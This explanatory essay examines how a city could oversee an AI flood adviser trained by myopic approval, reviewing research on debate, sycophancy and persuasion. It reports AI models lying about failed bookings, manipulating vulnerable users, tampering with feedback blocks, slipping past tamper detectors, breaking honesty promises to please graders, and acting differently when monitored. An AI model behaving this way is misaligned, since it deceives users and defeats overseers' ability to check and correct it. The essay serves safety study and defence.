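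Combining several people's answers by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier, because in panels of similar judges a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself. The opposite happened in diverse panels. These results support the city's mix of engineers, planners and residents, and suggest recording their votes separately.

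AI judges gained less from debate. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, and adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. If a city runs a successful trial with people and then replaces its panel with a cheaper AI judge, it may lose the accuracy it gained from debate.

The earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review suggest that debate helps when the debaters know more than the judge or are better at answering the question. An adviser may well know more than the panel about tide records, so a debate about the gauge could be useful. But neither side knows what the city's population will be in 2066, and debating it can't produce that knowledge, so the panel may simply favour the better speaker.

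Developers can also use debate during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first model replies and a judge gives a verdict. Carro and colleagues call this study the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary RL on AI ratings. They also mention a study in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning but taught the debaters to exploit the judge. A city that trains debaters should reward each one only for the verdict on the current claim. If it also rewards them for later verdicts, the debaters will have the long-term incentives that myopic training removed from the adviser.

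*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also uses debate to produce training rewards, and reviews earlier studies of AI assistance. AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but sometimes invented problems. In a comparison of four oversight games, debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method succeeded less often as the system became stronger. Upgrading the flood adviser can therefore make the panel's oversight worse, even if the panel stays the same.

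### Choosing an AI assistant for the panel

Even the most capable models may fall short of a professional's standard. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models real tasks from their research group, Epoch AI, such as planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

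In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the group's standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. A city therefore can't choose an assistant by its benchmark scores alone.

Both tests graded models on doing the work, whereas the panel's assistant would mostly judge it. The city would have to test the assistant's judgement separately, and should check whether it favours AI-written plans, particularly if the assistant and the adviser are the same model. The city could collect past recommendations from human planners and AI systems, have experienced engineers rank them without knowing who wrote them, and see whether the assistant's rankings match. If the assistant keeps ranking AI-written plans above human plans that the engineers preferred, the panel can still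 use it to look up tide records, but shouldn't use it to compare plans.

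## Protecting the overseer from persuasion

Suppose the adviser can recommend the same low wall in two ways. In one draft, it discloses that the harbour gauge sits behind a breakwater and may read low. In the other, it omits this and cites eleven reassuring studies. If the panel rates the first draft 0.5 and the second 0.8, myopic training teaches the adviser to write the second kind, just as ordinary RL would. Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper doesn't rule this out, because the adviser receives the extra 0.3 in the present step.

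Nobody can check the overseer's rating of long-term advice against events in 2066 while the adviser is still in use, so an adviser that learned to sound right could get good ratings throughout that time.

### What models learn from ratings

The best-known experiment on this has not held up well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They asked 45 people to judge the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. People approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the training than before, though it was barely more accurate. They accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The models had learned to invent convincing evidence and to write tangled programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

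In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the training code. The code had cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and the reward model never saw the story at all. They fixed both faults in one of the three set-ups, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the study with people, and they accept that training on human ratings creates an incentive to mislead.

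The corrected result is encouraging for claims a panel can check. For claims about 2066, the faulty version may be the better guide, because neither the adviser nor the panel can see the outcome, just as neither could see the ends of the cut stories. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy didn't fall, but it stayed close to chance, so the model learned very little from the ratings about being right.

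Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found worse behaviour when they trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the user asked for a booking and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users described temptations such as drug use to a chatbot therapist. Even when only 2% of these users would reward encouragement, the model learned to recognise that 2% from their background and encourage them to give in, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

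These conversations lasted one or two turns, so a short horizon would have offered little or no protection. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training. The study's main weakness is that language models played all the users.

A version of this problem reached ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

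OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. A city could easily do the same if it uses the panel's approval both to train an adviser and to judge it, because a more flattering adviser will then look like a better one.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may be sensible for a chatbot, but it lengthens the optimization horizon. A city that trained its adviser this way would bring back the incentive for multi-step hacks, and it still couldn't get ratings from 2066.

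### How a small bias grows

Raters don't have to like flattery very much for training to produce a lot of it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much. Suppose a user holds a false belief, and a share p of the model's answers agree with it before training. For light training, the change in that share is approximately

$$\beta \; p(1-p) \; (\text{average reward for agreeing} - \text{average reward for correcting})$$

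Here β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. With heavier training, the idealised result is that each answer's probability grows in proportion to

$$e^{\beta \times \text{reward}}$$

before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the panel wrongly believes the harbour gauge is reliable. It gives drafts that agree a rating of 0.7 and drafts that correct it a rating of 0.6. Before training, half of the adviser's drafts agree. With β at 10, training raises that share to 73%. With β at 30, it reaches 95%, although the ratings still differ by only 0.1. If only 1% of drafts had agreed before training, a β of 30 would have raised the share to 17%. A starting model whose drafts regularly correct the panel's mistake therefore gives some protection.

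Choosing among drafts has a similar effect even without training. Suppose 1% of drafts agree with the panel's mistake and those drafts always get the highest predicted ratings. If the city generates 50 drafts and sends the panel only the top one, that draft will agree with the mistake about 40% of the time. A city that uses predicted ratings to make a shortlist should also send the panel a few drafts chosen at random.

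Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement just enough to stop it from increasing. In the gauge example, the penalty would be 0.1, subtracted from the score of each draft that agrees with the panel. But whoever sets the penalty has to know that the panel is wrong about the gauge, and it would be simpler for them to tell the panel.

### How persuadable people are now

The experiments on learned persuasion used small models, and current models start out much more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well leading models and people persuaded others in text conversations about British policy. The models shifted participants' views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. That was 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions,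 even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a separate test, professional fundraisers increased donations from a £1 bonus by 6.6 pence, while an AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from saying more. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Persuasion was more closely related to the number of claims than to the number of accurate claims. Listeners were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were wrong.

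*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. A city choosing a base model for its adviser might reasonably count a model's persuasiveness against it.

Slow, covert persuasion had much less effect in the one large field test so far. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these arguments had moved support for a specific proposal by 1 percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to rule out zero. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the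 eight weeks and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points even though they recognised the attempt to persuade them.

This comparison is a problem for myopic training, which removes the adviser's incentive to influence the panel slowly across steps but not its incentive to persuade the panel in the present conversation. Reading the adviser's report is much more like the open conversation, since the panel has to consider the case. On this evidence, a city should first protect each rating from persuasion.

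The covert chatbot's small effect doesn't show that slow influence is harmless. The chatbot raised its subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the argument, whereas a flood panel would read every report. Low exposure only partly explains the small effect, because even among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was about a fifth of that of the open conversation. But those mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Nobody has tested what happens when the same people read a long, persuasive report from the same adviser every few years.

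A multi-step hack can also work without changing anyone's opinion. The tide-gauge trick changes which measurements the panel sees, and neither experiment studied anything like that. Both teams told their models to persuade instead of training them on ratings, and measured ordinary people's opinions on policy questions. Engineers rating a claim about a gauge may be harder to persuade, or only more confident.

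### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, developed a way to train on approval when the agent's actions can interfere with the ratings. Applied to the city, it works like this:

1. The adviser draws one recommendation for the city to follow.
2. It draws a second recommendation, independently, from the same policy.
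3. The city acts on the first.
4. The panel rates the second.
5. Training makes the second more or less likely according to that rating, and ignores the first.

Suppose the adviser is equally likely to recommend using the open-coast gauge, which deserves a rating of 0.7, or giving the panel a bigger budget, which deserves 0.5. If the city raises the budget, the grateful panel adds 0.4 to its next rating.

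| Recommendation | Deserved rating | Rating when the city has just acted on it | Average rating when the city's action is drawn separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the open-coast gauge | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Raise the panel's budget | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

With ordinary approval training, the budget recommendation scores 0.9 and the gauge recommendation 0.7. With separate draws, the panel is in a generous mood half the time when rating either recommendation. Both scores therefore rise by 0.2 on average, and the gauge recommendation comes out ahead by its true margin.

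The method assumes that interference adds the same amount to every rating the panel might give at that moment. In symbols, if a is the action taken and k the one rated,

$$\text{recorded rating} = \text{deserved rating}(k) + c(a)$$

Because the adviser draws a and k independently, c(a) carries no information about whether k was a good idea. Uesato and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the average update in their policy-gradient version is the same as it would be with honest ratings.

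The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Its feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. Standard RL agents tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. Myopic training on approval reduced this to 18–26%, depending on the algorithm, and decoupling reduced it to 6–12%. An agent whose feedback was out of reach still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the best decoupled agent did as well as could be expected. The ratings came from a network well trained on the task, and each figure is an average of two runs.

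Persuasion breaks the assumption. The panel can't rate a recommendation without reading it, and a persuasive report raises its own rating, not everyone's:

$$\text{recorded rating} = \text{deserved rating}(k) + c(k)$$

If a slick case for the low wall deserves 0.4 and reading it adds another 0.4, it gets 0.8 and scores higher than an honest recommendation that deserves 0.7, whatever the city did that day. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover them. They suspect the method might still work if the agent rarely picks such actions, but this offers little reassurance here because a language model writes something persuasive in nearly every report.

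A city that rates each recommendation before acting on it already has most of the protection that decoupling offers, because an action that hasn't happened can't affect its own rating. Decoupling is more useful for routine advice that the city follows at once and the panel reviews later. Even then, the panel spends part of its limited time rating recommendations that nobody will carry out.

### Rating claims without the pitch

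A more direct defence is to keep the adviser's persuasive writing away from the panel. A third party, perhaps a separate AI model, turns the report into a list of short claims in a standard format. The panel checks and rates these claims before it sees the recommendation.

Hackenburg and colleagues came close to testing this when they restricted the AI to messages of about 55 words, sent at the speed of a human typist. The AI made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and lost its advantage over the best-prepared debaters. But it still moved listeners nearly 10 points, about 70% as far as before. Shorter reports would therefore reduce an AI adviser's power to persuade but not eliminate it.

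Their main benefit may be that a panel can check twelve claims properly. It should check them against sources, because the listeners in these experiments were bad at judging claims by how they sounded. Such checks would also have exposed the chatbot's false claims in the RLHS shopping study. Checks help less with a claim about the city's population in 2066, which nobody can look up. The panel should mark such claims as judgments and give them no extra credit for appearing alongside a long list of verified facts.

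The panel will reject some good ideas that make no sense when shortened, as happens with any plan split into pieces. A summary also can't include the breakwater if it wasn't in the report.

### Opposing advisers

In a debate, the opposing adviser can mention the breakwater. Debate moderately improved people's accuracy in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. The persuasion results suggest that both advisers should also have the same limit on words and claims, because otherwise the panel may side with whichever makes more points.

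Having a second adviser argue against the first roughly doubles what the panel has to read, and it works best where one side can show that the other is wrong. If the advisers are copies of the same model, they may share a mistaken assumption about ice sheets and never argue about it. Both advisers also benefit from sounding certain, so the panel should be able to rule that neither has made its case.

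### Independent raters

An adviser can only exploit a particular person's weaknesses if it can tell who will rate it. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to target than users because the model usually knows nothing about them. Raters who chat with the model are an exception, since the conversation reveals information about the rater.

The city could therefore separate the officials who talk to the adviser from the people who rate it. It could draw the raters at random from a larger pool, perhaps including engineers from other cities, and keep their names and past ratings out of the adviser's input. Using the median of their ratings instead of the mean also helps. If nine raters would each give 0.5 and the adviser persuades one of them to give 1, the mean rises by about 0.06 but the median stays at 0.5.

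Using a random panel of overseers takes little effort and is worth doing, but it protects only against arguments tailored to a particular overseer. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was significant in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners they examined, so a style that persuades nearly everyone will also persuade a random panel. Panellists from outside the city also know less about it. In a small town with one harbour engineer, the adviser can easily guess who is on the panel.

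### Delay

Persuasion fades over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A panel could rate a recommendation, wait six months and rate it again from the list of claims. Training would use only the second rating. Flood planning on a five-year cycle usually leaves time for this.

A short pause would probably achieve less. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot present social media favourably, and about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. Waiting also doesn't separate good arguments from bad ones. The human debaters' effect had faded as well, and a panel that forgets a slick case for the low wall may also forget a sound case for moving it inland. The claims and evidence have to stay on file so that members can rebuild the argument.

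During the wait, the city must not act on the advice or show the panel any results that the adviser could have influenced. Either would turn the second rating into hindsight feedback. The adviser should also have no contact with the panel, since six months of follow-up messages would give it more opportunities to persuade.

### Audits with planted bad advice

The city can plant recommendations it knows are bad to test how easily its panel is persuaded. An engineer outside the panel picks a flawed plan, such as a wall designed from the sheltered gauge, and has the current adviser argue for it as well as it can. Members know that some reports are planted, but not which ones. The share of planted reports they approve is the rate at which they accept wrong answers, which Wen and colleagues also measured in their study. The city should measure this rate before training starts and again for each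 new version of the adviser. If it rises along with ordinary ratings, the adviser is probably getting more persuasive, not wiser.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the Wen team's models, whose misleading habits had developed during training. Those models came from the faulty set-up described earlier, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The auditors should still plant mistakes that real advisers and planners have made, not only ones that are easy to invent.

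General safety tests are not enough to catch manipulation. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test in April 2025, though the company later added one.

Audits take up a lot of a panel's time. If members reject all 20 planted reports, their true approval rate for such reports could still be as high as 14% (0.86²⁰ is about 5%). For a panel that rates a few dozen recommendations a year, 20 plants could be half its workload. The city could give most of them to a second panel with similar members, but it would then learn less about the people whose ratings train the adviser.

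The city should use the results to decide whether to use a version of the adviser, and should keep them out of the training reward. Uesato and colleagues penalised a standard RL agent whenever a detector caught it tampering. The agent learned to move blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Williams and colleagues saw a similar result when they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Their booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk people out of travelling.

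## Checking whether the trained system pursues later approval

A one-step horizon, far-sighted ratings and a well-protected panel control what training rewards, but they don't determine what the trained adviser aims at. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. As long as running right leads to the coin, nobody can tell from the program's behavior which of the two it is pursuing.

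The flood adviser could earn excellent ratings by aiming at the present rating, at all its ratings over forty years, or at keeping the city dry in 2066. Myopic training, in which the trainers count only the reward for the current step, therefore doesn't guarantee myopic cognition, in which the trained system aims at nothing beyond that step. An adviser with myopic cognition would still think about 2066, because the panel does and the adviser has to predict the panel's ratings. But it wouldn't give up any of today's rating to get something later.

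### Christiano's worry about goals on the inside

Christiano's agent, Arthur, has to predict how his overseer, Hugh, will rate an action, so he has to decide which calculations to run. If he runs one because it will improve his prediction, he is pursuing a goal, even though his final choice is approval-directed. A flood adviser might start by studying the panel's past votes, then look for ways to get more information about its members.

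*Approval directed agents* proposes making the internal steps approval-directed too, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly. Christiano thinks this could work better than simply maximising approval. An agent that searches for the highest rating will find the plans that Hugh overrates, but Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for his own mistakes.

The system can't choose every step by checking whether Hugh approves of it, because each check takes further steps. In Christiano's design, the lowest level follows fixed instructions and simple rules of thumb, as it must in any goal-directed program.

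This would suit a program that people assemble from parts they understand. Christiano was much less hopeful about searching through possible agents and keeping those that behave well, since an agent that maximised approval in every test might not do so elsewhere. Evolution, for example, selected humans for having offspring, but humans don't reliably maximise that. In 2014 he thought people were unlikely to build AI by searching like this, but training large language models looks more like that search than like assembly from approved parts. The panel could rate the adviser's written reasoning as well as its recommendations, but the adviser may not write down all of its reasoning.

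### Ngo's case against relying on the horizon

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training would make systems harder to train without making them clearly safer. He compared an agent trained by ordinary RL on some reward with one trained myopically on approval equal to the best return available after each action. Both agents do well by estimating the same numbers. If planning decades ahead helps the first agent find a good future, it also helps the second predict which action will get the highest approval. So the adviser has to reason more about the long term as the panel's foresight improves.

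Ngo also gave a formula that turns any approval function M into a reward R for ordinary RL, with the same best policy:

$$R(s,a) = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Here s′ is the situation that follows action a, and the maximum is the highest approval available there. In the two-year example, an independent review gets 0.7 now and at most 0.6 next year, while letting the adviser set the review's criteria gets 0.6 now and up to 0.95 next year. With γ = 1:

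$$\text{independent review: } 0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$$

$$\text{adviser's own criteria: } 0.6 - 0.95 = -0.35$$

The example ends next year, so there is nothing to subtract from next year's ratings, which stay at 0.6 and 0.95. The totals are therefore 0.7 for the review and 0.6 for the adviser's own criteria. Ordinary RL on this converted reward teaches the adviser to recommend the review, as myopic training does.

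A long horizon is therefore not dangerous in itself. It was dangerous in the original example because the trainers added up the raw ratings.

But the conversion works only if the trainers subtract the right maximum. Suppose they assume that no design can score above 0.6 next year and subtract 0.6 in both cases. The review still totals 0.7, but the adviser's own criteria now total 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.95 = 0.95, so the adviser again gets more reward from the hack. Ngo acknowledged that the maximum is hard to calculate when there are too many actions to check, though he expected trainers to get close. Training with a one-step horizon doesn't require this estimate. Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the MONA paper, accepted the equivalence but saw no point in using it. Approval already shows which action deserves the credit, whereas an agent trained on the converted reward has to work that out again.

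Ngo's main objection was that rating actions before seeing their results would slow development. AlphaGo's trainers only needed a program that could recognise a won game. He estimated that the project would have taken years or decades longer if they had first needed to understand the merits of each move. This objection is much weaker for a flood adviser. Ngo accepted that for plans lasting years or decades, waiting for results would take too long, so feedback would have to include predictions.

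He did acknowledge one difference between the two kinds of training. If an agent can raise its feedback at certain moments by tampering, ordinary RL gives it an incentive to steer towards those moments, while myopic training mostly doesn't. He thought this would rarely matter in practice, because an agent is unlikely to discover by chance how to rewrite its training code. However, an adviser could much more easily happen to find a sheltered tide gauge.

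### Shah's defence

Shah agreed with Ngo that myopic training probably wouldn't produce myopic cognition, but defended the training on other grounds. He argued that small errors in a reward can make a catastrophic strategy the best one, while small errors in approval are unlikely to do so. He gave the example of a program that learned to drive a racing boat in circles because that scored points, though a person rating each move would not have approved.

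Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the overseer approves of whatever should lead to more berries, the agent learns the same strategies as one rewarded for each berry, including any harmful ones. Shah expected the overseer to disapprove of any harmful strategy it saw. Ngo answered that an overseer who could spot such a strategy could just as well penalise it through a reward. He also questioned what counts as a small error, because one mistake in how the overseer judges can distort many ratings.

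Abram Demski, another participant, distinguished independent errors in an overseer's answers, which do limited harm, from errors that feed into many later judgments, which can do a lot. If tired panellists misread the cost of one pump, the city overpays for that pump, but if they all wrongly believe that the harbour gauge is reliable, they may approve walls that are too low for forty years, even though no single rating is off by much. Shah's defence is therefore stronger against carelessness than against a shared false belief.

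Shah also suggested that the overseer could watch a whole run and then rate each action separately. Ngo pointed out that this makes long manipulative plans possible again. If ten actions together fool the overseer about the result, the overseer will approve of all ten. Shah conceded that anyone worried about manipulation over a given number of actions should not wait that long before rating. Ngo called such training "semi-myopic", and it is a form of hindsight feedback.

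Ngo argued that an overseer who rates each action immediately may still be swayed by the system. He imagined a system that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda for AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, reads the propaganda in that prediction and is swayed by it. Ngo thought that an overseer whose predictions were too vague to contain the propaganda would also be unable to judge plans that depend on details, such as a plan for building a rocket.

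The loan experiment with a simulated outcome gives this some support, since the hack came back there under myopic training. But a flood panel can judge each recommendation by its own plans for the city, so it doesn't have to predict the adviser's future reports.

The two of them eventually traced their disagreement to whether people can rate an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they could, because people mostly act on habits and rules and only work out consequences when something is new. One such rule in flood planning is that nobody sets the criteria for reviewing their own design. A panel that follows it will mark down the adviser's own criteria without having to foresee next year's rating of 0.95. Rules like this are probably the easiest way for a city to get foresight, though they don't determine how high the wall should be.

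### Imitation instead of approval

Hubinger proposed avoiding the manipulation problem by training on imitation, which rewards the model only for matching an answer the overseer wrote independently. Hubinger's overseer, HCH, is an imagined person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. A model that only tried to match HCH at each step could give good long-term advice without aiming at a long-term result.

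Ngo granted that his argument about manipulation doesn't apply to imitation, but doubted that imitation could compete with other training methods. He also asked what would lead a model to think "I will match HCH" instead of adopting whatever goal HCH was pursuing.

Demski objected to calling this myopic, arguing that training a model one step at a time to copy an agent that ordinary RL has trained to plan ahead is hardly different from using ordinary RL. Hubinger replied that the models would differ internally. A true imitator copies even the original agent's quirks, whereas a model that optimizes for low error over many steps might give simpler answers now to make its later answers easier to match.

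Hubinger cared more about myopic cognition than myopic training, and thought it plausible that non-myopic training could also produce myopic cognition. Ngo, Shah and Demski agreed that myopic cognition would be valuable but thought myopic training was unlikely to produce it. Nobody in the exchange offered a reliable way to do so. A city that trains its adviser to copy a veteran planner would have the same problem, because the planner cares about later results and the adviser may learn to care about them too.

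### Byrnes on desires that training leaves alone

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes explains how a long-term aim could survive correct myopic training. He agrees that this kind of training solves one problem, in which an AI does something slightly manipulative, nobody notices, and training strengthens the habit. He worries more about an AI that behaves well throughout training and then misbehaves when the stakes are high.

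An AI that predicts its auditors' ratings has to form expectations about the future, because the ratings depend on what the auditors expect to happen. Since expecting certain futures goes along with high ratings, the AI may come to want those futures for their own sake. Byrnes concedes that if the AI ever gives up reward now to gain reward later, properly designed training will discourage that. But most of the time the AI can pursue the futures it wants without giving up any reward. An adviser that wants a dry city in 2066 will usually recommend what a competent panel likes, and each good rating then strengthens the desire. The adviser's desire and the panel's approval conflict when the panel is about to reject a barrier that the adviser considers essential. If the adviser misleads the panel at that point and the city starts building, a low rating afterwards comes too late to prevent it.

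Holden Karnofsky, whose version of the method Byrnes is assessing, considers this kind of failure noticeably less likely than one in which training directly rewards the wrong results. Byrnes bases his view on the assumption that future AI will learn by RL roughly as a brain does, and he says it may not apply to language models. The city's adviser would probably be a language model further trained with a good deal of RL, so it falls between the two cases.

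Byrnes also describes a drawback that matters for long-term advice. A planner who is unsure about the seabed might ask for two years of surveys before choosing a barrier. An adviser with myopic cognition has no use for the results, because they arrive after its rating. It will recommend surveys that look useful to the panel, whether or not they would resolve its own uncertainty. The panel can't easily check this, because it doesn't know what information the adviser already has. If training achieves myopic cognition, the panel will have to decide for itself what the city needs to find out.

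### Evidence that training strengthens grader-pleasing

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. They took the model from several stages of one OpenAI o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of the model at each stage and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse.

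Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In harmless matters of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model also sided more with the grader against users and leadership as training went on. When the documents set users against leadership instead, the results changed comparatively little. Training that taught a separate open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

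The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL on checkable tasks. But this was a small course project, and Olmo 3 differs in many ways from the model that showed the effect, so it is hard to say which result a city should expect from the model it buys.

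Neither study used myopic training. An approval-directed adviser that works as designed would count as a reward-seeker under this definition, because it does what it expects the panel to rate highly. The city needs to know whether the adviser also cares about later ratings, but these experiments didn't have the models choose between present and later reward.

The definition also covers different motives. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another aim, for example by avoiding retraining. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns against focusing on AIs that want a high reward in the current episode, because similar motives are about as plausible or more so and carry different risks.

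### Why a trait can spread when nobody rewards it

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, on RL. In its simplest experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of an action. An unrelated trait spread when the researchers made it more common among good actions and declined when they made it more common among bad ones. A trait that no action showed could not spread.

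The arithmetic used for flattery also applies to Byrnes's worry. Suppose one in ten of the adviser's drafts comes from reasoning that aims at a result in 2066. If those drafts are slightly better and are rated 0.70 while the others are rated 0.65, training at the earlier strength of β = 30 raises their share from 10% to 33%. If aiming at 2066 instead lowers their present rating, so that they get 0.65 and the others 0.70, their share falls to about 2%. Myopic training therefore removes long-term aims that lower present ratings, but it can spread long-term aims that raise them.

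Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, sets out a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same hypothesis. Working out what the grader rewards helps with every task, unlike a trick for sorting lists. A city that trains its adviser only on flood plans would add little variety, but the language model it starts from may already have been trained on a huge range of tasks.

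### Offering a lower rating now for higher ratings later

A builder can test whether the trained adviser pursues later approval by offering it the trade that Byrnes says training should discourage. The builder can use the two-year example and state the expected ratings in the materials the adviser reads. An adviser that aims only at its present rating recommends the independent review, which has an expected rating of 0.7 this year. An adviser that aims at its total rating recommends setting its own criteria, which lowers its expected rating by 0.1 this year but raises it by 0.35 next year.

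One offer doesn't tell the builder much. If w is the weight the adviser gives to next year's rating, it accepts when

$$0.35 \, w > \text{rating given up now}$$

An adviser that refuses to give up 0.1 may still have a w of up to 0.29. If it also refuses to give up 0.01, its w is below about 0.03. The builder should therefore include some offers in which the adviser gives up very little, and some whose benefits continue for several years.

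The adviser might also accept for a good reason, such as knowing that its criteria would lead to a safer wall. To separate the motives, the builder can change what the lower-rated option brings later and keep everything else the same:

| What the lower-rated option brings later | What acceptance suggests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The adviser misread the offer or doesn't follow ratings |
| Higher ratings, but no better protection | It pursues later approval |
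| Better protection, but no higher ratings | It pursues the city's long-term safety |
| The city keeps this version in use, with no other benefit | It pursues its own continuation |

An adviser whose aim leads it to accept in the third case has a reason to mislead the panel whenever it thinks the panel is wrong, so its acceptance is less welcome than it may sound.

Stating the ratings in the materials makes the test easy to recognise. Højmark and colleagues used a method that partly avoids this. To apply it, the builder would train one copy of the adviser on documents in which this year's panel prefers independent reviews and later panels reward designs that pass the adviser's own criteria, and another copy on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents have to cover both panels because, when the researchers described the wishes of only one authority, models inferred that the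 others agreed. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a coding style and inferred that the leadership must favour it too.

The builder then compares how often each copy recommends the adviser's own criteria, using the log-odds gap:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here p₁ is the share when later panels favour the adviser's own criteria, and p₂ is the share when this year's panel does. A positive gap means the adviser sides with the later panels. For comparison, the promise-breaking figures for o3 give a gap of about 0.7 early in training and 4.2 late. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. In a test with short Python tasks, it identified the right target each time. A builder should likewise train one adviser to pursue later ratings and confirm that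 the test detects it.

The test is most useful when the builder runs it before and after myopic training, and also on the copy with an eight-step horizon. If the eight-step copy accepts many offers and the one-step copy accepts none, the horizon has probably changed what the adviser aims at. If an adviser refuses every one of 300 varied offers, its true acceptance rate on similar offers is probably below 1%. No one appears to have published such a test on a model trained with MONA.

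### When the adviser suspects a test

That 1% applies only if the adviser behaves the same way outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering this possibility doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but the institute found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored.

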